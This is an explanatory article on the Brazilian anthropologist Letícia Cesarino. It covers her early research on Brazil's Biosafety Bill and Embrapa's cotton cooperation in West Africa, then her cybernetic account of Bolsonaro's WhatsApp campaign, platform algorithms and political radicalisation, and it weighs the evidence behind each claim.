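# Letícia Cesarino: from research on Brazilian cooperation with Africa to the anthropology of digital politics

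## Who is Letícia Cesarino, and what did she study before digital politics?

Letícia Cesarino is a Brazilian anthropologist at the Federal University of Santa Catarina (UFSC), in the south of Brazil. She is best known for using ideas from cybernetics to explain the digital politics of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022. This work began with the 2018 election campaign and has led to two books, the later of which (2026) is about radicalisation. She has also held a government post. Before turning to digital politics, she spent roughly a decade studying first a law on genetically modified crops and stem cells, and then Brazil's effort to share its agricultural science with African countries.

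Cesarino earned her first degree, in social sciences, from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in 2004. She completed a master's in anthropology at the University of Brasília in 2006 and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013, according to a biographical note from IHU (2021), a humanities institute at the Brazilian university Unisinos. The anthropologist Cori Hayden supervised her at Berkeley. CAPES, the Brazilian education ministry's agency for graduate study, and the Fulbright Foundation supported her first four years there, as Cesarino (2012) notes in *Anthropology of development and the challenge of South-South cooperation*. By January 2021 she was *professora adjunta*, a career rank at Brazil's federal universities, at UFSC, where she taught in the graduate programme in social anthropology.

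Ethnography, the classic method of anthropology, involves spending months with people in their own setting, observing what they do as well as listening to what they say. Much of Cesarino's work belongs to the anthropology of science and technology, the study of how people make, move and use scientific knowledge and technical systems. Someone in this field might follow a seed variety from a laboratory to a farm and ask who altered it on the way, and what had to change around it before it would grow. Cybernetics, which became central to her work only later, is the study of how systems such as animals, machines and societies regulate themselves through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room as it heats up and switches the heating off when the room is warm enough.

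### Soya and embryos in Congress

Cesarino's first long piece of research was her master's thesis, *Acendendo as luzes da ciência para iluminar o caminho do progresso* (roughly "Lighting the lights of science to illuminate the path of progress"), which she defended on 13 October 2006. It followed Brazil's Biosafety Bill through Congress from October 2003 to March 2005. She worked largely from documents, a method she called documentary ethnography. She read what legislators and experts had said in plenary, in committee and at public hearings, and used the speeches to work out who opposed whom.

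The bill combined two disputes. One was over genetically modified organisms, especially the transgenic soya that farmers in Rio Grande do Sul had been planting since at least 1997 while its legal status remained unsettled. The other was over frozen human embryos, which scientists and patients' groups wanted to make available for stem-cell research and a Christian lobby wanted to protect. Cesarino approached both through Bruno Latour, the French theorist of science, whom she had first read as an undergraduate after coming to the social sciences by way of Marx. Latour's "symmetrical anthropology" drops the assumption that scientists deal with nature and politicians with society. He argues that modern societies officially separate the two but constantly mix them in practice. A parliament deciding whether an embryo is a subject with rights or a research material is a very clear example, since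 the scientists at the hearings could not settle the question for it.

Cesarino found that the winning side argued in the same way about soya and about embryos. It weighed costs against benefits and presented legislators with a series of accomplished facts. Experts and politicians could dispute where the limits of nature lay, but economic and technological progress remained a "given" that was much harder to challenge. Her evidence is strong on how each side justified itself in public, but speeches in formal sessions are a weaker guide to why legislators voted as they did, because the speeches reveal little about bargaining outside the chamber.

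### Brazil as a provider of aid

Cesarino continued to study experts in her Berkeley doctorate, this time in Brazil's cooperation with Africa. South-South cooperation is technical or economic assistance between developing countries. Brazil expanded its role in it during the 2000s, as did China, India, South Africa and others. Embrapa, Brazil's national agricultural research corporation, was the country's main provider of cooperation in farming. In her thesis, *South-South Cooperation Across the Atlantic*, Cesarino asked what was new about this cooperation and what relations it was creating between Brazilians and Africans. She did her research in Brazil, Mali, Burkina Faso and Ghana, working in Portuguese, English and French. She felt lucky to have already had some training in English and French, because Brazilian universities would not have given her the time or money to learn them from scratch.

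Brazil rejects the label "donor". It transfers no money directly and stays outside the OECD committee where rich countries coordinate their aid. Under its official principles, projects should respond to a partner's request, carry no political conditions, and draw on something that has already worked in Brazil. Cesarino's thesis first examines this claim to be different. Where Brazilian practice did follow the principles, she attributed this less to a coherent alternative policy than to organisational "fragility" compared with Northern aid. A provider with few staff and little money abroad is in a weak position to dictate to its partners.

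Cesarino took her approach to the projects from Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist best known for her work on Melanesia. While most accounts of aid begin with finished units (a donor country, a recipient country, a technology) and then describe how they connect, Strathern begins with the relations and treats persons and things as taking shape within them. On this view, "Brazil" and "Africa" are not fixed settings for the transfer of a cotton plant, so people in a training room or on a trial plot have to establish what the two places have in common and why a Brazilian technique should matter in Mali. Cesarino calls this work context-making, and it is the theme that connects her chapters.

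### Culture in the speeches, soil in the projects

Brazilian diplomats said that culture was what Brazil and Africa shared. Official speeches presented the slave trade's legacy as a bond that gave Brazil both a debt to repay and a natural ease with African partners. Cesarino traced this language to Gilberto Freyre, whose *Casa-Grande & Senzala* (1933) portrayed Brazil as a harmonious mixture of races. She argued that the emphasis on culture had for at least fifty years hidden other important sides of Brazil's dealings with Africa, and she found that it did not easily fit the projects she observed. The administrators of cooperation alluded to Freyre's picture far more often than the people who carried out the work. When discussing farming, people mainly spoke of shared climates and soils, and of the shared experience of farming on the edge of the world economy.

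Cesarino calls the official view "nation-building Orientalism". Edward Said had used "Orientalism" to describe how British, French and later American scholarship created an image of the East that served imperial power. Brazil had no empire in Africa, but she argues that its image of Africa served domestic arguments about the place of the descendants of Africans in the Brazilian nation, and that it also expressed Brazil's sense of standing below Europe and the United States.

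She set out the background to this idea in *Brazilian Postcoloniality and South-South Cooperation*, an essay in the journal *P: Portuguese Cultural Studies* (autumn 2012). In it she disagrees with scholars such as the sociologist Sérgio Tavolaro, who want to stop describing Brazil as incompletely modern and count it as one of many equally valid modernities. Cesarino doubts that redescribing the country can remove the feeling of incompleteness from Brazilians' understanding of themselves. She also thinks Tavolaro's approach wastes the classic essays on the national character. She is less interested in whether Freyre, or Euclides da Cunha in *Os Sertões* (1902), described Brazil accurately than in how their influential books helped make the nation they described. Da Cunha's book is her best example of how unstable the categories were. He began from European theories that ranked the people of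 the backlands below those of the coast, and ended by praising the backlanders as the more authentic Brazilians and accusing the coastal elite of neglecting them.

### Cotton-4, step by step

Embrapa worked with its African counterparts partly through training courses and partly by adapting and transferring technology. Cesarino describes the courses, in which Brazilian researchers showed visiting colleagues what Embrapa had done, as "demonstration rather than intervention". She argues that they did more to start relations where almost none had existed than to pass on knowledge, and at a price Brazil could afford. Her description is fair for a first meeting, but starting relations is a lenient standard for judging a programme, since almost any well-run course will do that to some extent.

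The technology projects had a harder goal, and the last two chapters of the Berkeley thesis are about one of them, Cotton-4, which joined Embrapa with Mali, Burkina Faso, Benin and Chad. The project grew out of Brazil's challenge to United States cotton subsidies at the World Trade Organization in the mid-2000s. Such subsidies also hurt West African growers by pushing down the world price. The project document on file with the United Nations Development Programme names Mali's agriculture minister, Tiémoko Sangaré, as the official responsible for his country's request, so at least formally the project followed the rule that partners ask first. Embrapa carried out the project, and Mali's institution was the Institut d'Économie Rurale, the country's agricultural research institute.

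The project defined the problem as low cotton yields, and Embrapa offered a package with three parts. No-till farming means sowing without ploughing, which leaves the remains of the last crop on the ground to protect the soil. Integrated pest management combines several ways of controlling insects, so farmers depend less on routine spraying. Plant breeding would supply cotton varieties suited to the region. Researchers first had to test and adjust all three under West African conditions.

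Much of this centred on a research station at Sotuba, in Mali. The Agência Brasileira de Cooperação, the government agency that manages Brazil's cooperation abroad, reports in its evaluation of the project that Cotton-4 built a new centre there with offices, a meeting room and an entomology laboratory. A coordinator lived in Bamako, the Malian capital, and each partner institution named a contact person. The partners rated Embrapa's technicians very highly, but problems with financial management and administrative procedures disrupted the timetable.

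In Brazilian agricultural cooperation as a whole, Cesarino explains, the direct partner is a research institute, and the African side is largely responsible for bringing techniques from the institute to farmers. African researchers also supplied the description of the farmers the work was meant to help. Sometimes, unexpectedly, they described people whom earlier development projects had failed to rescue.

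Cesarino's conclusion about Cotton-4 draws on Latour again. She agrees with his followers that a technique and the place it is moved to have to change together, whereas in the simple picture of technology transfer a finished technique arrives and either works or fails. But she thinks they have paid too little attention to scaling and control. Scaling is roughly how the people involved decide whether a problem or a result counts at the size of a plot, a station or a country. Control matters because a breeding trial yields a usable result only if someone can keep the equipment running, the staff at work and the money arriving. The partners could not all do this equally well, and the people on the project saw this mainly as a gap in capacities, and much less as a difference between two kinds of place. That view is in tension with an official language of similarity and exchange between equals.

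She studied the project while adaptation was still under way, so she could discuss its "potential for robustness" but not its results. Benin and Chad are also not among the countries where she gathered material. Her account is therefore good evidence of how such a project comes together, but not of whether West African farmers ended up growing more cotton.

### An anthropology built on Northern aid

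After her fieldwork, Cesarino complained that anthropologists had studied development for decades but had drawn almost all of their cases from aid by the United States, Europe and the multilateral agencies that rich countries lead. In the 2012 article, she examines which of their main ideas hold for Brazilian cooperation.

The best known comes from James Ferguson's *The Anti-Politics Machine*, a study of a rural project in Lesotho funded by Canada and the World Bank. The project failed by its own standards, but Ferguson argued that it extended the reach of the state bureaucracy and turned poverty from a political matter into a technical one. He and many who followed him relied on Michel Foucault, especially his concept of "governmentality", a kind of power that works by shaping how people conduct themselves, often through expert knowledge.

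Cesarino replies that most of Brazil's projects are too small to remake anyone's habits or administration. They seldom reach villages, and Brazil lacks the dense network of offices it would need. She adds that Foucault's method is most useful where the rule of law and neutral science conceal power. In much of the global South, power is visible without a theorist's help, and the discourse of South-South cooperation openly addresses unequal trade and sovereignty. She keeps the concept of governmentality, but suggests looking for it inside the Brazilian agencies themselves or in projects they share with Northern donors.

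Cesarino argues that Brazilian cooperation with Africa is political from the start at the level of the world economy, but becomes less so closer to the ground. The African partners, rather than the Brazilian staff, usually manage local power struggles. Cotton-4 illustrates both levels, but it is somewhat awkward for her case. It arose from a fight over subsidies, yet it defined the problem as one of yields, which is close to the move from politics to technique that Ferguson described in Lesotho. Cesarino herself concedes that the discourse denouncing inequality between countries contains very little about inequality within them.

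Critics of Northern aid often point to an industry of agencies and consultants whose careers depend on the aid continuing. Cesarino noticed that the Brazilians she met were instead mostly scientists and officials on loan from state institutions, and that some set aside their own research for projects that did nothing for their careers. The cooperation agency's evaluation of Cotton-4 supports her observation, since interviews in Brazil for that study pointed to a need for incentives that would let researchers take part.

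Cesarino attributes the contrast between Brazilian and Northern aid to both principle and budget. She reports that Brazil's cooperation agency was already moving from small, short projects to larger "structuring" ones, sometimes with Northern money, and cites Pró-Savana in Mozambique as an upcoming example. If working on a small scale kept Brazil from behaving like the World Bank, growth would make the old critique of Northern aid relevant again. Many of her comparisons are explicitly provisional. She describes some as "likely" and says that only detailed ethnography could settle others. She also warns that China, which has far more money, is an exception to much of what she says about the other countries.

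Perhaps the most durable idea in the article is that Brazil wants the rich countries to recognise it as an equal while defining itself by opposition to them. She calls this a "double-bind", a term that goes back to Gregory Bateson, the anthropologist whose cybernetics she later applied to Brazilian politics.

Studying officials also posed a practical problem. Unlike the villagers in a classic ethnography, who rarely read the book, development staff can read it, dispute it and complain to the author's university, as happened to the British anthropologist David Mosse. Cesarino's hosts sometimes took her for an evaluator, and some still hoped for useful feedback after she told them that her research was not of that kind. A senior official at the cooperation agency in Brasília pointed out of the window at the National Congress and told her that the legislators had not noticed the agency's work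 yet, but that when they did, it would need results to show them.

### After the boom

Cesarino (2015) returned to the subject in *Brazil as an Emerging Donor in Africa's Agricultural Sector*, which compares two projects that Embrapa was then running on the continent. Her title calls Brazil a "donor", a label the country declines. She gave a history of South-South cooperation before the comparison, and used both to assess whether such cooperation could make international development political again, a question that her dispute with Ferguson's followers had left open.

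The federal government had pushed Embrapa into this work under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, president from 2003 to 2010. After he left office, foreign policy changed, Embrapa reassessed its activities abroad, and its role in the cooperation shrank. Cesarino discussed this decline, from Lula to Bolsonaro, in a 2019 chapter. Her thesis had found the cooperation fragile, because it relied on borrowed scientists and a thin organisation. This probably made it hard for Brazil to impose itself on its partners, but also left few people in Brasília with a stake in continuing the programme.

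## How did she come to study digital politics around the 2018 election?

Cesarino took up digital research because students asked her to. She already worked on technology, and more of social life was moving online, but the field was only starting to interest anthropologists. She told Fernández and Dalmolin (2025), in *Fenômenos tecnopolíticos e dinâmicas antiestruturais na era das plataformas*, that she began supervising students and doing research in this field shortly before the presidential election of October 2018. Bolsonaro's campaign then became her subject. She had already published on politics, in an article on Lula's inauguration as a ritual that renewed the bond between a leader and the people he represents.

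Her question came from a conversation in her family. In *On Digital Populism in Brazil* (2019), Cesarino recalls the "culture shock" of learning that a close relative, whom she describes as tolerant and peace-loving, meant to vote for Bolsonaro, whom Cesarino considered racist and homophobic. The two women seemed to be talking about different men. Looking for the reason, Cesarino found that her relative received texts, memes, audio clips and videos every day through WhatsApp that Cesarino had never seen in her own online bubble. She is open about her progressive politics and studied Bolsonaro's supporters as an opponent of their candidate.

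### Ten months of WhatsApp messages

Brazil had about 120 million WhatsApp users in 2018. During the campaign, the polling institute Datafolha found that 60 per cent of Bolsonaro's voters got information through the app, the highest share for any candidate. Cesarino (2020) cites these figures in *Como vencer uma eleição sem sair de casa* ("How to win an election without leaving home"), her fullest account of how she studied the campaign.

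She began systematic work in September 2018, and the article draws on ten months of it, almost all online. She started with what her relative received, dozens of new items a day. She then moved on to large public groups of Bolsonaro supporters and followed their links to YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and alternative news sites. In some groups only the administrators could post, and they often used American or Portuguese phone numbers. Many of these groups were for women or for people in a particular state or city, and she joined several of them. Other groups, with up to 256 members (then the app's limit), let anyone post, though most people just forwarded things.

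She could follow at most four or five groups at a time because her phone ran short of memory. She could not keep everything, so each day she downloaded the items that seemed to her most typical of the patterns she kept seeing. Such a collection is enough to show that a pattern existed and how it worked, but not to count, for example, how many messages attacked the press. It also cannot be used to compare Bolsonaro with other candidates, because she collected only from his side.

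### Laclau's theory and the five functions

To sort the material, Cesarino turned to Ernesto Laclau, an Argentine political theorist who developed his account of populism from movements such as Peronism, long before social media. Laclau defined populism as a way of putting together a "people". In his view, it has no fixed ideology, can belong to the left or the right, and is present to some degree in all politics.

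The process starts with groups whose demands the existing order has failed to meet. These demands may have little in common, such as safer streets, lower taxes, or a return to what one group sees as decent morals. A leader who claims to come from outside the system links them into what Laclau calls a chain of equivalence, so that each stands for the same general grievance. As the chain grows, the words that hold it together have to become vaguer. "Nation", "order" and "change" work well because every group can give them its own meaning, and Laclau calls such words empty signifiers. The chain also needs an enemy, since people who disagree about nearly everything may still agree on whom they oppose. In this, Laclau and his collaborator Chantal Mouffe follow the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy.

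Cesarino found that five functions covered practically everything she had collected. The first two come directly from Laclau. Some messages drew a line against the enemy, for instance by setting the red of the Workers' Party against the green and yellow of the flag. Others tied the leader to ordinary people, using the cheap Casio watch and Bic pen that became emblems of Bolsonaro's simplicity. The third function was to keep people mobilised with alarms, often through audio clips in which a supposed prosecutor or embassy employee revealed a plot. The fourth was to turn around opponents' accusations and slogans, including the feminist "fight like a girl". In the fifth, the campaign tried to replace the press and academic experts with its own channels, and Bolsonaro told followers to switch off the television and watch his live broadcasts. In *Identidade e representação no bolsonarismo* (2019),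 Cesarino acknowledges that the last three functions, though compatible with Laclau, may come from military strategy or marketing.

The theory is most useful for explaining how a man with Bolsonaro's reputation won votes from women and from black and gay Brazilians. Cesarino observed that the memes set feminist, black and gay activists against "good citizens", rather than women against men or black people against white people. Anyone who did not identify with the activists could be a good citizen. The memes extended this opposition to economics through the word *mamata*, roughly an easy life at public expense, by showing the same activists living off the taxes of people who really worked. Cesarino therefore treats the slogan "conservative in customs, liberal in the economy" as a single appeal with two sides. The enemy's symbols could be as empty as the leader's. Supporters made countless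 versions of the "gay kit", school material that they attributed to Fernando Haddad, the Workers' Party candidate, although she notes that nobody had ever seen the original.

Cesarino thought the material matched Laclau's ideas so closely that the match needed explaining. She concluded that some kind of "science of populism" had guided the people who first produced the material, and pointed to the connection between Bolsonaro's son Eduardo and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. She acknowledges that nobody can say whether Laclau's own books played a part.

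This conclusion goes further than her evidence. She chose items for their recurring patterns and recognised those patterns with Laclau's theory in mind, so they were likely to fit it. A theory in which all politics involves populism will fit many campaigns, and she concedes that other candidates may have used some of the same tactics. She also offers a simpler explanation for the uniformity, which is that people who spend time in the groups pick up the patterns without a manual and reproduce them. Press reports of paid bulk messaging do suggest organisation, but bulk messaging doesn't require a theory of populism.

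In *Of what is Bolsonaro the name?*, Rodrigo Nunes objects to Laclau's theory itself, which he thinks exaggerates what leaders do and plays down the ties through which people mobilize one another. Cesarino's account is less open to this objection because in it supporters do much of the mobilizing themselves.

### The digital body of the king

On 6 September 2018 a man stabbed Bolsonaro at a campaign event in Juiz de Fora, Minas Gerais. While he recovered in hospital, supporters campaigned in his name. They called themselves "Jair's marketers", and later his inspectors, his shield and his army. Cesarino called this the digital body of the king, after Ernst Kantorowicz's study of the medieval belief that a king had both a body that could fall ill and die and a body politic that could not. She argues that the supporters' online activity took the place of Bolsonaro's injured body, and that they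 experienced the attack on him as an attack on the country.

She considers this the main difference between digital populism and the older kind. Earlier populists depended heavily on their own skill as speakers, whereas Bolsonaro's followers adopted the technique and repeated it at their own scale. Cesarino calls the result fractal, meaning that its small parts repeat the pattern of the whole. Many followers also felt they could reach him directly. "Share until it reaches the president" was a common prompt, and in office Bolsonaro encouraged the hope by presenting measures such as a lower import tax on video games as answers to requests on social media. Cesarino considers this directness an illusion, since influencers and algorithms still mediate between him and his followers.

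The claim that the digital body won votes is harder to establish. Cesarino writes that Bolsonaro had been stuck at around 20 per cent and began to climb immediately after the attack, which she takes as clear evidence of the digital body's effect. But sympathy and heavy news coverage could have produced the same rise, and the Workers' Party replaced the imprisoned Lula with Haddad only days later. Her material cannot separate these causes. She began collecting it systematically in the month of the attack, so she has hardly any record of the groups from before it.

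Followers who believe they can reach the president directly may also feel they can do without experts. Cesarino takes this up in *What the Brazilian 2018 Elections Tell Us about Post-Truth*, an essay for the journal *Cultural Anthropology*'s website. She starts from Latour and Steve Woolgar's definition of reality as the set of statements that are too hard to change. In a post-truth condition, then, people can challenge almost any statement with little or no difficulty. In the groups, she saw people decide what to believe by trusting a video over a statistic, looking for hidden connections behind events, or asking which side a speaker was on. One Bolsonaro voter told her on Twitter that in the end it was "all a matter of choice".

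### One candidate, many pictures

Isabela Kalil and colleagues (2018), who studied Bolsonaro's supporters offline, thought his frequent self-contradictions helped him, though his opponents took them for incompetence. Kalil's team identified at least sixteen types of supporter and compared him to a kaleidoscope, because he could take a different form for each. Cesarino adopted the image. A mother worried about her children's morals, a father afraid of crime and a young man with insecure work could each see a Bolsonaro who spoke to that concern, without having to reconcile him with the versions other supporters saw.

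In the United States, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had become notorious for using personal data to aim messages at particular voters. Cesarino thinks WhatsApp users in Brazil produced a similar effect mostly by hand. She draws on João Guilherme dos Santos and colleagues (2019), who traced how election content spread through the app from a few central accounts to large political groups, and then to family groups and private chats. Cesarino suggests that ordinary users did the targeting by forwarding each item to the friends and relatives most likely to respond to it. This is the best-supported part of her campaign study, because Kalil's offline research and the network measurements agree with what she saw in the messages.

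### Why digital anthropology is not ethnography

Supporters this varied are difficult to study by the classic method. A researcher can get to know a few of them well, online and offline, but Cesarino told Fernández and Dalmolin that nobody can do this for all the segments at once, from evangelicals to libertarians to advocates of military intervention.

In 2019 she called her campaign research digital ethnography, and in 2020 she named the British anthropologist Daniel Miller as its inspiration. She then published *Antropologia digital não é etnografia* (2021) ("Digital anthropology is not ethnography"). She wrote it partly to help her students, because conferences often rejected papers of theirs that contained no ethnography, saying they were not anthropology.

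Miller's own work is good evidence for the method she was questioning. He and Don Slater studied internet cafés in Trinidad by looking at people's online and offline lives together. He later coordinated *Why We Post*, a comparison of social media in many parts of the world. Its researchers immersed themselves in users' offline lives because they saw no other way to understand something so intimate. A platform's design is a poor guide to what people will do with it. Cesarino credits the project with correcting theories that gave machines too much weight.

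She is less satisfied with a study by Elisabetta Costa, who did her fieldwork for the project in Turkey. The American researcher danah boyd had argued that social media causes "context collapse", meaning that audiences people normally keep apart, such as family and colleagues, end up in one place. Costa replied that this did not happen in Turkey, where users kept them apart by running several accounts. One man had twelve Facebook profiles. Cesarino draws the opposite conclusion from his case. She argues that someone who needs twelve profiles is fighting a design that pushes everything together, and that users in a Turkish city have little influence over designers in Silicon Valley. Her reading is persuasive, but it also depends on Costa's fieldwork.

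Cesarino takes her title, and the distinction behind it, from Tim Ingold, another British anthropologist. For Ingold, ethnography means describing the lives of particular people, while anthropology means thinking with those people about the conditions and possibilities of human life in general. Neither he nor Cesarino wants to give up fieldwork. She extends his general inquiry to what people share with animals and machines, but accepts his warning that organisms and machines are different kinds of thing. Online, people always deal with algorithms as well as with other people. Even the developers cannot fully see how these algorithms work, and some of their effects appear only across large numbers of users, so an observer who sits beside a few users will miss a good deal.

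Cesarino uses what Gregory Bateson called cybernetic explanation, rather than treating ethnography as the whole of anthropology. This approach looks for patterns in the relations between people and things before asking what any one of them caused. She adds concepts that earlier anthropologists developed from fieldwork in other societies. She still values ethnography that reaches beyond individual users, such as Crystal Abidin's work on how influencers in Singapore adapt to platforms.

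This approach also lets an anthropologist use other people's observations. In *How Social Media Affords Populist Politics*, Cesarino compares Bolsonaro with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, drawing largely on a study by Subir Sinha. (A technology "affords" what it makes easy to do without causing it.) Both men used WhatsApp to get around the press and took up themes from their followers. Bolsonaro's supporters told critics to go to Cuba or Venezuela, and Modi's told them to go to Pakistan. Because the two countries are very different, Cesarino infers from these similarities that the platforms they share may be part of the explanation. That is plausible, but both men won, and a proper test would also need to include politicians who used the same apps in the same way and lost.

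### Working with the Bahia lab

To study larger numbers of people, Cesarino combined anthropology with computation, working with the Digital Humanities Lab at the Federal University of Bahia. She told Fernández and Dalmolin that the collaboration went back to her work on the 2018 election. In her 2020 article, she credits no lab and describes only messages she had picked by hand, so the computational work probably developed mostly afterwards. That work followed Bolsonaro's supporters through his years in government, the 2022 election and the attack on government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023.

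The partners built a data platform where researchers can process the material, display it in different ways and study patterns across the whole set rather than a single user or influencer. They can see when a theme appears, how it spreads and which themes grow as it fades, as happened with successive stories about election fraud. Researchers still have to read the messages, because two stories with almost no words in common may serve the same purpose for the people who share them.

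The platform makes up for a weakness of the 2018 study, when Cesarino could keep only what caught her eye, but selection is still a problem. In the interview she does not explain how the lab chose its sources or sorted the messages, and a rise on a graph means little without that information. The data are also limited evidence of who is directing a group. Cesarino says that at some point academic research has to give way to judicial investigation, which can look into people who steer others while hiding among ordinary users.

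Data of this kind also can't explain why a given person was persuaded. Someone who forwards a message may believe it, find it funny or want to annoy someone. In her 2020 article, Cesarino cites a survey in which almost 90 per cent of Bolsonaro's voters believed false stories they had seen during the election, but people may also believe a story because they already support the candidate. In a note to the 2019 article, she acknowledges that the first stage of the project did not systematically study how users received the messages. Her evidence on this was anecdotal and came mainly from one informant, the relative whose vote had prompted the research. The supporters she talked to online all denied being naive or manipulated. When she describes what drew poor young men to Bolsonaro, she cites Rosana Pinheiro-Machado and Lucia Scalco, who had done long fieldwork with young people on the outskirts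 of Porto Alegre.

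## How does she explain political radicalisation through cybernetics?

Laclau's theory helped Cesarino describe the 2018 campaign, but it could not explain why this kind of politics did so well on social media. She worked out an answer in her November 2022 book, *O mundo do avesso* (roughly "The world turned inside out"). She treats Bolsonaro's movement and the alternative medicine of the Covid-19 pandemic as results of the same process, in which feedback drives people away from shared institutions.

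### Bateson's feedback and Turner's rituals

Gregory Bateson took part in the original cybernetics movement of the 1940s, and most of the theory in the book comes from him. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which counteracts a change. In positive feedback, each response amplifies whatever provoked it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. Bateson called one social form of this schismogenesis, in which two groups each react to the other in a way that provokes more of the same, and they move further apart. If nothing checks them, the result may be a runaway, in which feedback reinforces itself until the system escapes control. Cesarino (2025), in *Algoritmos e radicalização*, gives the Cold War nuclear arms race as an example of a runaway that people managed to contain.

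Bateson's broader view, the ecology of mind, is that mind lies in circuits linking organisms and their environment, not inside individuals alone. A Bolsonaro supporter would then form one circuit with their phone, the software and their contacts. In a review of the book, *O mundo do avesso by Letícia Cesarino is a work that requires courage*, Domingues (2024) explains that Cesarino contrasts this approach with "positive" explanation, which runs in a line from cause to effect. A positive explanation of a false story might name its writer, while a cybernetic one would look at how people's reactions to the story shaped the next version and who received it.

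Cesarino takes the idea of antistructure from Victor Turner, a British anthropologist who studied ritual in central Africa. He observed that rituals can temporarily suspend ordinary ranks and rules, and that people behave differently in this in-between state. She combines this with Thomas Kuhn's history of science. Kuhn argued that scientists working within an accepted framework push aside results that do not fit, until these anomalies pile up and trust in the framework collapses, at which point what was marginal can move to the centre.

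From these sources she develops the term "antistructural public" for a public that forms outside and against the norms of the press, science and established parties. The term covers Bolsonaro's supporters, conspiracy theorists and followers of alternative sciences. The comparison with Kuhn is loose in one respect, because in his account a new framework replaces an old one partly by solving problems the old one could not, and the flat-Earth theory has not solved any such problems.

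### How one public becomes two

Cesarino told Fernández and Dalmolin that two elements sum up the book, one about time and the other about space. The element about time is permanent crisis. Platforms deliver news in real time and make their money by holding attention, so users meet one emergency after another and have to join in on whatever is trending if they want a response. She argues that people facing threat and uncertainty imitate each other more, as other mammals do. The software does not take into account whether a post is true or decent, and gossip, violence and conspiracy theories hold attention well.

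The element of space is the way platforms group users. To sell advertising, they put together people who behave alike, a practice researchers call homophily. In her 2025 article, Cesarino gives the example of someone who often clicks on alternative medicine and starts to receive anti-vaccine posts. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the software has placed that person near other users who like both.

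Cesarino claims that grouping people by similarity splits them into two sides, though it could instead produce many niches. Her reason is that a system that creates a lot of identity on one side has to compensate with a lot of difference on the other, which she calls a mathematical principle that holds for any system. This is probably the weakest step in the argument. She stated the principle to her interviewers without deriving it, and music fans form clusters online without dividing into two hostile camps. In her own material, the shared enemy turns many niches into two sides, and Laclau's theory had already explained that without any algorithms.

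She says the most extreme difference is something identical to oneself but reversed, an idea that gives the book its title. The material she studied portrayed the right's women as beautiful and its people as honest, and the left's women as ugly and its people as crooks. She adds a second inversion, borrowing the idea of a "double twist" from the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. The two sides have unequal standing, because the left appears as a mere faction while the right stands for the nation, God and the good citizen. Supporters who see politics this way can regard an electoral defeat as an attack on the country.

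Meanwhile the centre weakens. Before Bolsonaro, the Workers' Party and its main rival, the Brazilian Social Democracy Party, marked the limits within which national politics swung. Bolsonaro went outside those limits by saying that winning an election was not enough and that the system itself had to change. Cesarino compares the press, universities and science to a body that keeps others in orbit. As their pull weakens, an alternative centre with opposite rules draws in people on extreme paths. New go-betweens, such as the health influencers without medical training whom Domingues mentions, replace the old ones.

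Cesarino applied the same analysis to material from the pandemic and found that the doctors promoting "early treatment" for Covid-19 had formed a public with much the same structure. Anti-vaccine groups only partly overlapped with Bolsonaro's supporters, so she was not just studying the same people twice. But she already had the theory when she studied the pandemic material, and both cases come from Brazil within a few years of each other.

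### The loss of trust in experts

The 2021 article *Pós-Verdade e a Crise do Sistema de Peritos* ("Post-truth and the crisis of expert systems") explains the idea of a weakening centre at greater length. Cesarino returns to Latour and Woolgar's laboratory study, this time for its account of disorder. At the start of an experiment, many statements about a substance seem almost equally likely. Instruments, controls and peer review rule most of them out. In the language of information theory, the laboratory reduces entropy, or disorder. She points out that the word "control" once referred to a second roll of records used to check the first. Experts provide society with something like that second roll, and post-truth sets in when people stop trusting it.

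Cesarino had already described Bolsonaro's supporters deciding what to believe based on what they could see for themselves, hidden connections, or which side a speaker was on. An example in the article combines all three. In 2019, during a controversy over fires in the Amazon, Bolsonaro disputed data from Brazil's space research institute. He said that "by our feeling" the figures did not match the truth, and that the institute's director seemed to be working for some NGO.

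She also compares conspiracy theories with witchcraft among the Azande of central Africa, which the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described. A fact-checker can refute one story and leave its audience ready to believe the next, just as an Azande person could doubt a particular accusation without doubting witchcraft itself. The important difference, in her view, is that the Azande knew they were vulnerable to hidden forces and knew how to protect themselves, while many internet users do not think anyone can influence them.

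In this article, Cesarino attributes radicalisation to both platforms and economic changes that began in the 1970s. She argues that opening science to the market let interest groups weaken scientific consensus, as with climate change, and that insecure work made people want order and punishment. She follows the historian of economic thought Philip Mirowski in his reading of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought the market processed information better than any planner or scientist could, so truth could only emerge afterwards, from competition. Cesarino sees a similar rule on platforms, where statements come to count as true by spreading.

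Cesarino calls it an open controversy whether YouTube's algorithm promotes conspiracy theories. She also finds related habits on the left, such as treating personal experience as the only legitimate basis for speaking. Her main thesis is a working hypothesis that neoliberalism, populism, disinformation and social media are different angles on a single phenomenon. Treating them together helps her notice resemblances but makes it very difficult to say how much each one contributed to radicalisation.

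### Facilitated, not caused

Cesarino consistently says that platforms facilitate far-right politics but do not cause it. She draws here on the concept of affordance, which she takes from the psychologist James Gibson. Fear of an enemy and imitation in a crisis are much older than the internet, but in her view platforms make it easier to build a political force out of them. In her 2021 article on digital anthropology, she described the antistructural effects of platformisation (the spread of commercial platforms as intermediaries in social life) as unintended but systemic. Users' clicks change what the software shows them, which in turn changes what they click next, so she does not look for a first cause in this loop.

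This is a sensible answer to the charge that she thinks machines decide elections, but it also makes her claim harder to test. Bolsonaro's victory in 2018 and his defeat in 2022, with the same platforms available, both fit the claim, because something can make winning easier without being enough. A test would have to specify how much easier winning becomes, and compared with what.

### From printed ballots to 8 January

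Cesarino's most developed example is the claim that Brazil's electronic voting machines were open to fraud. She followed it with the Bahia lab in a project that IPIE, an international panel of researchers on the information environment, describes as a study of political misinformation and violence on Brazilian Telegram. She told Fernández and Dalmolin that suspicion carried over from the pandemic to the election and moved in overlapping waves. The demand for a printed record of each vote came first, and as it faded, attacks on opinion polls grew. Throughout these changes of subject, the audience stayed in what she calls a constant conspiratorial vibration.

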